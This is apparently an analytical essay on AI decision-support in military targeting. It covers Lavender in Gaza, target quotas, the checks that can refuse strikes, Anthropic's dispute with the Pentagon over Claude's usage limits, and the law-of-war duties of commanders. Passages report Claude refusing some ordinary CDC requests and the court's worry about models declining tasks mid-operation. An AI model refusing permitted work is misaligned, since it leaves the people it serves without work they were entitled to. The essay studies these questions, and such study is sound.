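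The best-known claim about Lavender is that officers spent 20 seconds on each target. The figure comes from one officer, B., who was describing his own work on one step of the review. He said that at this stage he only confirmed that the person was a man, for example by listening to a voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. An estimate of civilian harm still had to follow. The IDF doesn't address the figure in its account, but such a check would break the rules it sets out there.

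B. said he did dozens of these checks a day. Even 60 would take only 20 minutes, so a lack of time can't fully explain why he didn't look longer, unless other duties filled his shift. His own explanation was that the system usually got it right and nobody required more. The checks also couldn't catch the error he considered most common, in which a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man.

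Kingsley's reporting suggests how both accounts could be partly true. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking varied between units. Some units confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The military denied that this was its policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. A unit under pressure can skip independent review even when written procedure requires it, and outsiders can't tell how many units did so. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* judges that the tools served speed more than accuracy, but says that outsiders can't fully verify the claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

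The IDF also told the Washington Post, in a statement carried by NZ Herald, that the tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage". That could be true of each strike when compared with the same strike planned by hand. But it doesn't address the complaint about the limits, because more accurate software can't protect civilians whose deaths orders already allow.

### Political pressure and target numbers

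Policy, the third of Clausewitz's forces, should restrain passion by tying violence to a purpose, but it can also pass the public's anger down the chain of command. On the day of the attack, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said of the places where Hamas operated, "we will turn them into rubble". The political scientist Todd Hall, whose work Gardner also reviews, argues that leaders sometimes display anger deliberately to show an enemy how much they care, and may then find it hard to stop feeling angry. A leader who has publicly promised destruction will also find it awkward to announce a stricter limit on civilian deaths soon afterwards.

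Much of the pressure was numerical. Five officers told Kingsley's team that superiors encouraged many of them to propose a certain number of targets each day. The air force had used up much of its prewar list of carefully researched targets within days, so officers had to find new ones fast. The military also publicized its totals. By mid-December 2023 it had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). Michael Schmitt, a law scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers might read even the order that strikes endanger no more than 500 civilians a day as a quota to fill.

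A target quota indirectly sets the minimum score for accepting a target. In the earlier example of 1,000 scored buildings, 40 score 95 percent and another 60 score 85 percent. A commander who requires a score of at least 90 percent gets 40 targets. If headquarters demands 100, the staff can meet the quota only by adding the 60 buildings that score 85 percent, about nine of which will be civilian. Nobody has decided that civilians matter less, so a lawyer reviewing the orders wouldn't find such a decision.

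American leaders have publicly pressed for fewer restraints. In February 2025, CBS News reported that Defense Secretary Hegseth had eased the limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional war zones. That September he told hundreds of generals and admirals at Quantico, Virginia, that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". By then he had dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. During the 2026 war with Iran, American officials publicized the number of targets struck, as Israel had done.

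None of this proves that anyone changed a setting in Maven, and the rules of engagement for Iran are secret. But officers notice which mistakes will get them into trouble. An officer who rejects a target that turns out to be a missile store may have to explain that decision. Approving a strike on a building that turns out to be a school should bring worse consequences, yet nine months after the Minab strike the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry. If leaders also mock caution in speeches, an officer can reasonably conclude that rejecting a real target is more dangerous for a career than hitting a school, which lowers the threshold for approving strikes even if no one orders it.

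Rivalry with other powers adds pressure to adopt AI quickly. The White House called its July 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment. There is a sound military reason for haste, since an army whose opponent finds its artillery first will lose soldiers. Wounded pride may also play a part, as Lebow's account of standing would predict. Rivalry is a reason to get good software early, but it doesn't justify a higher limit on civilian deaths, because a force can adopt faster software and keep its old limits. The pressure for speed affects the risk to civilians mainly through testing, because a force that must field a new model within 30 days has little time to learn where the model fails.

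Shared systems also extend the reach of a political decision. In Ynet's *Seconds that save lives*, an Israeli colonel says that in the more recent campaign in Iran and Lebanon, everyone from headquarters to the individual pilot had the same system and data. That should reduce confusion and friendly fire, but it would also let a change in the rules reach every unit almost at once, before the more cautious commanders had time to object.

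### Telling anger from military need

In answer to the charge of vengeance, a senior Israeli officer told the Times that the military's leadership changed the rules because it believed the country's existence was at stake. Hamas fighters were still inside Israel, and commanders also feared an invasion from Lebanon. The military also points to the tunnels and to fighters who hide among civilians. On this view, the targets had become more valuable, so the army could accept more civilian harm in destroying them.

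The limits alone don't show who is right. Raising the limit for a given type of target from 5 civilians to 20 could mean that destroying the target had become four times as valuable, or equally that a civilian life counted for a quarter as much as before, because the order gives only the ratio. Likewise, in the threshold formula, doubling B has the same effect as halving C. Fear makes it even harder to tell, because frightened leaders may sincerely overestimate the danger, and some of their fear may be justified.

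If military need explains the higher limit, the limit should have risen most for the targets that posed the greatest threat, such as rocket crews about to fire, whereas anger would raise it less selectively. The order applied the same limit of 20 civilian deaths to the lowest-ranking fighters in their homes, whom one of Abraham's sources called "garbage targets", and this counts against the military's explanation. The military could reply that it meant to destroy Hamas as an army, which requires killing its ordinary soldiers. That argument has force, but it explains why these fighters were targets better than it explains why the military would accept up to 20 civilian deaths to kill each one.

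Easy precautions are more revealing. If a crew has a small bomb that would do the job, military need can't explain using a large one. Kingsley's team found that the air force sometimes dropped one-ton bombs when a smaller munition would have achieved the same goal. Haste or shortages could explain some of this, since the air force was running low on guidance kits by November. To check for shortages, an investigator would need the stock records for each base and day. Unnecessary harm would be much harder to excuse on days when suitable bombs were plentiful.

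A limit justified by an emergency should fall when the emergency passes. The November order came after about four weeks, which fits a fading threat but also fading rage, growing foreign pressure and a dwindling supply of bombs. The written record from October 7 might be more informative. If staff estimated how many lives a limit of 20 would save compared with a limit of 10, the leadership was at least weighing need. If nobody considered 10, the decision looks like those Rosen describes, which people make before they have any alternatives to consider.

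The cleanest test of whether emotion affects targeting would use incidental emotions, which are unrelated to the decision being made. Targeting staff review many cases that have nothing to do with the day's news, so researchers with access to the logs could compare how often officers approved similar targets on the day after a funeral for soldiers from their own unit and on other days. The funeral would not make the targets more valuable, so a jump in approvals would suggest that emotion had influenced the decisions. A military could run this test on itself at almost no cost. The test would work less well for a single order from the top, because there would be no similar orders on ordinary days to compare it with.

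The public evidence suggests that military need explains only part of the loosening of restraints in Gaza. The fear of a wider war was real, and it would probably have led even a much calmer leadership to loosen some restraints. But need does not explain well why the military dropped easy precautions and was slow to act on warnings from its own analysts. The officers who spoke of revenge were describing colleagues they worked beside, though they were a self-selected group, and several had come to regret what they did.

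### When public anger tightens the rules

Anger at the killing of civilians can also restrain an armed force. Israel tightened its limits in November 2023 amid what Kingsley's team calls a global outcry, and some of Abraham's sources credited American pressure with ending the mass bombing of junior militants in their homes. Another source, E., said the army had stopped mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah, and both explanations could be right. The new rules were still looser than those before the war and let mid-ranking officers approve most strikes that endangered up to 10 people.

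A tighter limit does change what happens. B. complained that when the limit fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers couldn't bomb a house if the whole family was home. His complaint is also evidence that the limit worked. The officers' mood hadn't necessarily improved, but the rule stopped some strikes they wanted to carry out, and some families presumably lived because of it.

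An older example comes from Afghanistan, where American air strikes killed dozens of civilians in the village of Granai in May 2009. Afghans, including President Hamid Karzai, protested. That July the new American commander, Stanley McChrystal, restricted air strikes on houses because he thought he could not win the war if it turned the population against him. The United Nations attributed 28 percent fewer civilian deaths to government and international forces in 2009 than in 2008, although the order covered only the second half of the year. Many soldiers resented the restrictions and said they put troops in danger. Their complaint deserves weight, because a rule that protects civilians can shift some of the risk to the soldiers who follow it.

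In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists showed that the targeted driver worked for an aid group. A year later the defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, approved a plan for the armed forces to reduce harm to civilians. The plan set up a center for this work, which had shrunk to nine employees by the end of 2025.

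Outrage protects some civilians much better than others. Kingsley's team knew of only two Israeli officers who had lost their jobs over the air campaign. They had overseen a drone strike that killed several foreign aid workers, whose deaths angered governments whose support Israel needed. Eleven officers involved in choosing targets said the military rarely tried to count the Palestinian civilians it killed in a strike. In most cases, therefore, neither commanders nor the public had a death toll that might have caused outrage.

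## Who can refuse, restrict or stop a military use of AI

A limit on civilian deaths works only if somebody can enforce it, including against the leaders who set it. Many people and organizations could in principle stop an unlawful or mistaken strike, from the soldier who fires the missile to the company that sells the software. But each needs particular information to do so, and a government that finds them inconvenient can replace them or withhold that information.

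| Who | Information they need | What they can stop | How a government can remove the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier or junior officer | What is at the target | Their own part in the strike | Replace the person or automate the job |
| Commander | How often the system is wrong | Any strike or system under their command | Relieve the commander or withhold reports |
| Military lawyer | The evidence behind the target, and time to read it | Nothing directly, since a commander can overrule the advice | Dismiss or reassign the lawyer |
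| Civilian-harm specialist | Who uses the target and the buildings around it | Nothing directly | Cut the staff |
| Inspector general | Logs, messages and witnesses | Nothing directly, but can report wrongdoing | Dismiss the inspector or block the inquiry |
| Court | A case from someone with the right to sue | A policy or a penalty, but rarely a strike | Persuade judges to leave the matter to the executive |
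| Legislature | Documents and briefings | Funding, programs and some wars | Withhold information or rely on a friendly majority |
| Supplier | How the model behaves, and how the military uses it | The next sale | Buy from someone else |

Lawyers, civilian-harm specialists and inspectors can't cancel a strike themselves. Their work protects civilians only if a commander listens, which is least likely when superiors are asking for more targets.

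### Soldiers and commanders

Under American military law, service members must obey lawful orders and can normally presume that an order is lawful unless it is plainly criminal. A soldier who carries out an unlawful order can't use the order as a defense if he knew it was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense would have known.

The duty to refuse protects people much better against visible crimes than against errors in a database. At My Lai in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson saw American soldiers killing Vietnamese villagers and landed his aircraft between the soldiers and some of the people they were chasing. He could intervene because he saw what was happening. A sailor who launches a cruise missile at coordinates labelled "rocket store" cannot see the target, and so has no reason to refuse even if the building is full of grain.

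Officers who review targets can also refuse a target by saying that the evidence isn't good enough. Judging the evidence is their job, so this isn't disobedience. Such refusals probably prevent far more deaths than open defiance does, but a target quota discourages them.

Refusing is also risky. A service member who refuses an order that turns out to be lawful can face a court martial. In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with military or intelligence backgrounds, posted a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. President Trump called the video seditious. Hegseth then moved to reduce the retirement rank of one of the six, Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy captain, until a federal judge blocked him in February 2026. The episode could discourage junior officers, who have less legal and political support than a senator, from refusing orders.

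Commanders have more power to stop a strike and face more legal risk. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is criminally liable for subordinates' war crimes if the commander knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Because commanders can be liable for what they should have known, they have a personal reason to ask how often the software is wrong.

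The doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. Software isn't a subordinate in law, and an officer who honestly believes a false label may have committed no crime. A commander who keeps using a system after reports of frequent errors might still be guilty of his own recklessness or neglect of duty. Regular error reports would therefore alert commanders to the problem and remove the excuse that they didn't know. The everyday powers of command are probably more useful than the threat of prosecution. Stanley McChrystal needed no new law to restrict air strikes on Afghan houses, and a commander today could switch a system off or raise its threshold.

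### Lawyers and civilian-harm staff

Federal law forbids Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice that military lawyers give commanders, but it gives the most senior lawyers much less protection against losing their jobs.

On February 21, 2025, Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Navy's had already retired, so he dismissed only two. He said they weren't well suited to the job and that he didn't want lawyers to be "roadblocks" to presidential orders. In late August he approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges, to help with a backlog of more than three million cases. The first 25 started in October, so the loan probably took few lawyers away from targeting work at first.

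Hegseth's complaint has some basis. People can die when a lawyer delays a lawful strike on a rocket crew, and a defense secretary has to be able to choose senior advisers. But the reason he gave is a problem, because a lawyer who has seen superiors dismissed as possible roadblocks may phrase the next objection more gently or judge a doubtful target barely acceptable, and no record would show that this had happened.

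AI also makes it harder for lawyers to review targets well. A lawyer who reviews only a summary can't find errors in the evidence it leaves out. An armed force that prepares targets faster therefore needs more lawyers, or needs to give its lawyers more time, to keep the same quality of review.

Civilian-harm specialists study who lives and works around a target, and what went wrong in earlier strikes. Congress wrote their main office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law in December 2022. News outlets reported in March 2025 that the Pentagon planned to close it, along with the policy office that oversaw this work. The statute prevented Hegseth from abolishing the center on his own authority, but it didn't stop him from cutting it. The staff shrank by 78 percent during 2025, and Central Command had only one civilian-harm specialist left by the time of the Minab strike.

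Hegseth had made "lethality" the department's priority, and has argued for years that lawyers and restrictive rules make it harder for American troops to win. Defenders of the cuts could add that commanders have the same legal duty to protect civilians whether or not a separate office exists. That argument would be good if commanders' own staffs had taken over the work, but at Central Command the cuts also removed the people who did it inside the headquarters. Legislators who want such an office to survive a hostile secretary would need to require that it exist and also specify its staff and its place in the approval process.

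### Inspectors, courts and legislatures

The Pentagon's inspector general can demand documents and interview witnesses to find out, for example, who changed a setting in a targeting system. The defense secretary can block inquiries that involve operational plans or intelligence if he judges that national security requires it, but he must tell Congress why. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office that independently tests new weapons and software from 94 people to 46, saying it duplicated other work.

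American courts hardly ever review a strike. In 1998 cruise missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that officials had linked to chemical weapons and Osama bin Laden. The owners said this was a mistake and sued. In 2010 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the case because it considered the justification for the strike a political question that judges couldn't decide. The families of Minab would probably face the same obstacle. A contractor that loses government business can get into court much more easily, as Anthropic did in 2026.

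Legislatures have stronger tools if a majority wants to use them. In December 2025 Congress withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unedited video of American strikes on suspected drug boats. Members of both parties wanted to know why American forces had fired again during a strike that September, killing two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The money was trivial for the Pentagon, but the condition was specific and easy to check. Congress could similarly withhold money until the Pentagon hands over the logs of a targeting system.

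Inquiries often come late. In June 2015 a Dutch aircraft bombed an Islamic State explosives factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the secondary explosions killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch parliament did not learn that its air force was responsible until 2019, after journalists found out. A commission reported in January 2025, almost ten years after the strike. In that time, a military that retrained its AI models every few months would have replaced them dozens of times, and investigators could reconstruct the models' output only if someone had kept the old versions.

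### Fewer people who could refuse

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the most extreme way automation could weaken these checks. People who want to seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom have refused. If AI systems could do the work of those soldiers and officials, a small group of leaders would need far fewer willing helpers. The argument also applies to unlawful orders that are not part of a coup.

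Replacing soldiers with machines might remove a check on unlawful orders. In 1956, an Israeli border police commander ordered his men to shoot villagers who broke a new curfew, including labourers coming home from the fields who hadn't heard about it. Most of his officers avoided carrying out the order, but one platoon, at Kafr Qasim, obeyed and killed nearly fifty people. A machine enforcing the curfew could have applied the order in every village. An Israeli court later held that soldiers must refuse an order when its illegality is as obvious as a black flag flying above it.

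Suppose an unlawful strike needs the cooperation of 20 people, each of whom has a 5 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one refuses is about 64 percent. If software reduces the number needed to two, that chance falls to about 10 percent.

The calculation overstates the protection a large staff provides, because people in the same headquarters don't decide independently. They see the same labels, fear the same superiors and are reassured by each other's silence. A commander can also replace someone who refuses. If all 20 see a school marked as a naval building, none of them has reason to object. Having more people helps most when an order looks wrong to those who receive it, and very little when the data is false.

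One reply to Davidson and his co-authors is that software can make orders easier to trace. A general can lower a standard in a conversation that nobody writes down. If he has to lower a threshold in a targeting system, a log can record who changed it, when, and how many strikes followed, which may deter him. The log can also give some protection to an officer who objects, because it can prove that she objected.

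Logs are an advantage, but they don't replace refusal, which can prevent a death. A log mostly helps afterwards, and only if somebody outside the chain of command can read it. The Pentagon presumably has such records for the Minab school but has not released its findings. Logs do little to deter leaders who expect to control the investigation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want AI systems to follow the law and refuse to assist in a coup. Refusals could then come from AI as well as from people. This protection would be only as good as the training, and anyone able to retrain a model could remove its refusals from every headquarters at once. The military would also have to accept a model that sometimes refuses, a possibility the Pentagon treated as a threat to national security in 2026.

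### Anthropic's two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Much of what the public knows about the later dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's August 27 ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

The military version of Claude came with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. Its usage policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

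In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for a department-wide platform called GenAI.mil and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous killing and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law hadn't anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it couldn't accept those limits.

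The Pentagon's January 9 strategy had told officials to put the term "any lawful use" in every contract for AI services. On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, an emergency law, to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

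Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that depended on them six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter arrived on March 4. That morning the Pentagon's chief negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

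The war with Iran began the day after the ban, and American forces relied on Claude in it even though the government had just declared the product a security risk. The Trumpet's *Pentagon labels Anthropic a ‘supply-chain risk’* relays reports that the military used Claude in the war for tasks including intelligence analysis and target evaluation, and had earlier used it in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Accounts conflict on whether Claude suggested targets in Iran.

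### Two rulings on one dispute

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so the company had to sue in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Northern District of California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk defined in the law | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or manipulate a system |
| Why the government acted | To punish a critic | Anthropic refused a contract term that the department considered essential |
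| Anthropic's control over Claude | It can't access, alter or shut down a deployed model | It builds in restrictions, which have stopped tasks for government users |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | The department gave prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

The different wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement, since an American company is more plausibly "any person" than an "adversary". The courts also read the same events differently. During an operation that used Claude, an Anthropic executive spoke to another software vendor about that use. Lin found no sign that the company had tried to stop anything, and noted that Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas described a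 dispute over whether the contract barred this use, and said the dispute left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.

Both courts are partly right on the technical question. Anthropic can't access a deployed model, so Michael's warning that it might disable Claude in the middle of an operation had little basis. But Claude keeps its training once deployed, and a model can decline a task without instructions from its developer. The government's lawyers often cited an incident in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, so it could look for such refusals in advance, though no test can cover everything a commander might ask.

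The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That worry is a good reason to avoid a model for urgent tasks but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, because every supplier trains its models to decline some requests. By the time of Lin's ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was relying mainly on a lack of trust in the company.

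Both cases depend on how far judges should defer to officials who cite national security. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military technology during a war. A brief that Gibson Dunn (2026) filed for 149 former judges argues that ordinary judicial review has no exception for national security. Tuli (2026), in *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext*, wants courts to separate real security judgments from pretexts. Lin's ruling suggests one way to do this without military expertise, by comparing what officials said with what they did. Officials who truly feared sabotage would hardly have threatened to compel Anthropic to supply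 the same software, or kept discussing the use of its next model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) argues that Congress had other threats in mind when it wrote the law. A bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). The request was still pending in November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) said the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

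For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems. Lin struck down the government-wide ban and the order that barred contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. The Justice Department had already retreated from the broadest reading of that order by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The administration is divided. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Pentagon restated its position in September after remarks by the commerce secretary.

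### Whether a supplier should set limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His argument deserves a serious answer, despite the insults that came with it. Voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. If every supplier set its own limits, an officer would have to know which company's model each system used before using it. A company might also choose worse limits than Anthropic's. One with large sales in China, for example, could forbid the use of its software to defend Taiwan.

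Michael said Anthropic had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would grant an exception to one of its limits only if Pentagon officials called the company in real time. A commander under missile attack should not have to wait for a company's permission. Anthropic and the Pentagon could have avoided this by agreeing on exceptions in advance, for instance for defense against incoming missiles. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

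A supplier can answer that it is deciding only what it will sell, not how the military fights. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon "makes military decisions" and said his proposals came from knowing how these models fail. An engine maker does much the same when it specifies a temperature above which its engine isn't safe. The dispute in the case was over whether the Pentagon could punish Anthropic for declining, since nobody disputed that it could buy from someone else. A right to decline means little if using it can cost a company billions of dollars. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic made this argument in its request for a rehearing. In March two writers at Lawfare argued that Claude raised genuine concerns about Anthropic's reliability as a supplier, but that the designation went beyond what the law allowed.

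The engine analogy fits Anthropic's limit on letting Claude select and attack targets better than its limit on surveillance. Whether Claude can select and attack targets safely is largely a technical question. Anthropic has relevant knowledge as the maker, and good test results should eventually end the restriction. The surveillance limit is more political. The worry there is that Claude may be excellent at combining Americans' location data, purchases and messages. Amodei may well be right that the law hasn't caught up, but the authority to update it belongs to elected legislators rather than to him.

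The government's alternative, "all lawful uses", depends on who decides what is lawful. In a secret program, the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide first. If their superiors have removed the most independent lawyers, courts won't review strikes and Congress doesn't ask about them, the standard restrains the military very little. Hegseth's argument for leaving limits to public institutions is therefore strongest when those institutions work well, and his own cuts have weakened that argument.

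### What Anthropic's limits could stop

Anthropic's limits didn't apply to most of what AI does in targeting. An officer could use Claude to summarize intelligence or compare targets, then approve a strike, without breaching either limit. Even if Claude had recommended the school at Minab as a target, a person probably approved the strike, so it wouldn't have counted as autonomous warfare. Anthropic also couldn't see the military's requests, so it wouldn't have known about a breach unless somebody told it.

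The Pentagon could also replace the supplier, though not immediately. It planned to remove Anthropic's products by the end of August. In September, officials expected to move all classified work off them by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) cites an October 5 BBC report that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, and attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained it. Google, xAI and OpenAI have taken on more of the work. A supplier whose model is deeply integrated into military systems evidently has some bargaining power, but in this case it lasted about eight months.

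The effect of one supplier's refusal then depends largely on what the others accept. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. By its published terms, the military may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Because the Pentagon writes department policy, it may be able to loosen this limit without asking OpenAI. OpenAI also runs its own safety software and has security-cleared staff involved. Amodei, whose company competes with OpenAI, called these protections "safety theater" in an internal memo. Google reportedly accepted "any lawful government purpose" in April, under terms that discourage the same two uses but give it no right to veto lawful operations. xAI had already agreed to all lawful uses.

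The Pentagon would have found it much harder to avoid the limits if all the leading suppliers had insisted on the same ones. That would have protected people from some dangerous uses, but it would also have let a handful of companies set national policy together, which would have made Hegseth's objection much stronger.

Anthropic's refusal helped public institutions by exposing contract terms that would otherwise have stayed private, giving judges a reason to examine the Pentagon's conduct, and drawing the attention of members of Congress, some of whom have since proposed limits of their own. It did not restore the independence of military lawyers or return civilian-harm specialists to Central Command. A supplier's conscience is a poor substitute for those lawyers and specialists, because the supplier can't see the target and the Pentagon can replace it.

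A contract could give public institutions a role in overseeing exceptions to a supplier's limits. If the Pentagon wanted an exception, it could notify the armed services committees and the inspector general instead of asking the company for permission, and keep a record that both could inspect. A commander facing an emergency could act first and explain within days. This would end the company's veto, but the Pentagon could no longer change the terms without telling anyone outside the department.

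## What law and policy require of human decision-makers

The Pentagon asked its AI suppliers to accept "all lawful uses", which makes the law the main limit on what the software may do. The law of war places many duties on people who plan and approve attacks, but very little of it concerns the tools they use. Most government policies written specifically for military AI cover autonomous weapons and leave out the decision-support systems that armed forces use every day.

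### What a reasonable commander must do

The duties of distinction, proportionality and precautions appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the three duties bind every state as customary law. The treaty's rules on precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which includes more people than the officer who gives the final approval.

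Courts judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have expected from an attack, not simply by the number of dead, because an attack can go wrong in ways nobody could foresee. In 2003, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this test to Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general who had besieged Sarajevo. They asked whether a well-informed person in his position, "making reasonable use of the information available", could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

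Software can make this test stricter or looser. A commander who ignores a program's warning that the warehouse has changed since the last check is in a worse legal position than one who never had the program. But people also judge what is reasonable by what other commanders do. If most accept a ranked list without opening the evidence, that may start to look normal. Human Rights Watch warns that this could gradually lower the standard of civilian protection.

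Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries most about the proportionality judgment, in which a commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage. The two have no common unit, so the commander has to reason about the particular attack, including what the target threatens and who might be harmed. Armed forces already bring numbers into this judgment through casualty models, blast calculations and limits on expected deaths. Dorsey sees AI as the next step in that trend, and thinks its speed and scale will make commanders more likely to treat a calculation as the answer. A strike could then be "algorithmically justified" and still be unlawful. She accepts that the same tools can sometimes help protect civilians.

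Suppose a commander's orders allow up to ten expected civilian deaths, and a program estimates that striking a warehouse would kill six civilians. The strike is within her orders, but the law also requires her to judge whether six deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage she expects. They would be if the warehouse held four rockets too corroded to fire. If it held missiles due to hit a city within the hour, even 12 deaths might not be excessive. She can't rely on the limit to decide this, because whoever set it didn't know what was in the warehouse.

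The opposing view is that the law regulates what an attack does and leaves commanders free to choose how they decide. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* takes roughly this position on autonomous weapons. It finds no general ban on autonomy and places legal duties on people rather than on weapons. On this view, a commander may rely on intuition, a committee or a computer, as long as the target is lawful, the expected harm isn't excessive and she has taken feasible precautions. Refusing to use software that estimates harm better than her staff does might breach her duty to take precautions.

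This view is persuasive about estimates, since nothing in the treaty requires a person to calculate the six deaths by hand. It is less persuasive about the law as a whole, because several precautions are duties to act. A commander who attacks the warehouse without checking it has failed to verify the target, even if it turns out to hold rockets. A program also cannot decide what is "excessive" without using somebody's values. Dorsey's argument therefore holds in a narrower form, in which software may estimate the harm but a responsible person must decide whether it is too much for this target.

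The law sets no minimum time for the decision. Human Rights Watch argues that the decision-maker must have the training, information, time and procedures to exercise real judgment. It adds that neither choosing faster software nor crowding the first-day target list, as at Minab, excuses a force for skipping checks. Courts have had little chance to test that argument.

Additional Protocol I requires its parties to review the legality of new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Lawyers disagree about whether this requirement covers a program that only recommends targets. If it doesn't, a state can put such a program into service without any legal review of how it works.

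### Human judgment in Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". American officials defend the vagueness by saying that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the setting. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles over open sea needs less supervision than a drone hunting vehicles in a town. They also say that people can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it manually. Both points are sensible, but without any minimum for the time, information or skill that judgment requires, a reviewer has no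 standard for assessing a weapon.

The wording also concerns whether a weapon's design allows human judgment, not whether anyone exercises it. The Patriot crews who confirmed mistaken engagements in 2003 could have refused, so a system like theirs might well meet the requirement. A separate provision requires the people who use these weapons to act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, which mostly refers them to the general law.

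The directive doesn't cover decision-support systems because they are not weapons. A drone that picks its own targets normally needs approval from senior officials before development and again before it enters service, but software that proposes a thousand buildings for people to approve doesn't need either approval. The Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI do cover such software, but they call for staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care", again without defining "appropriate". Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than replace them.

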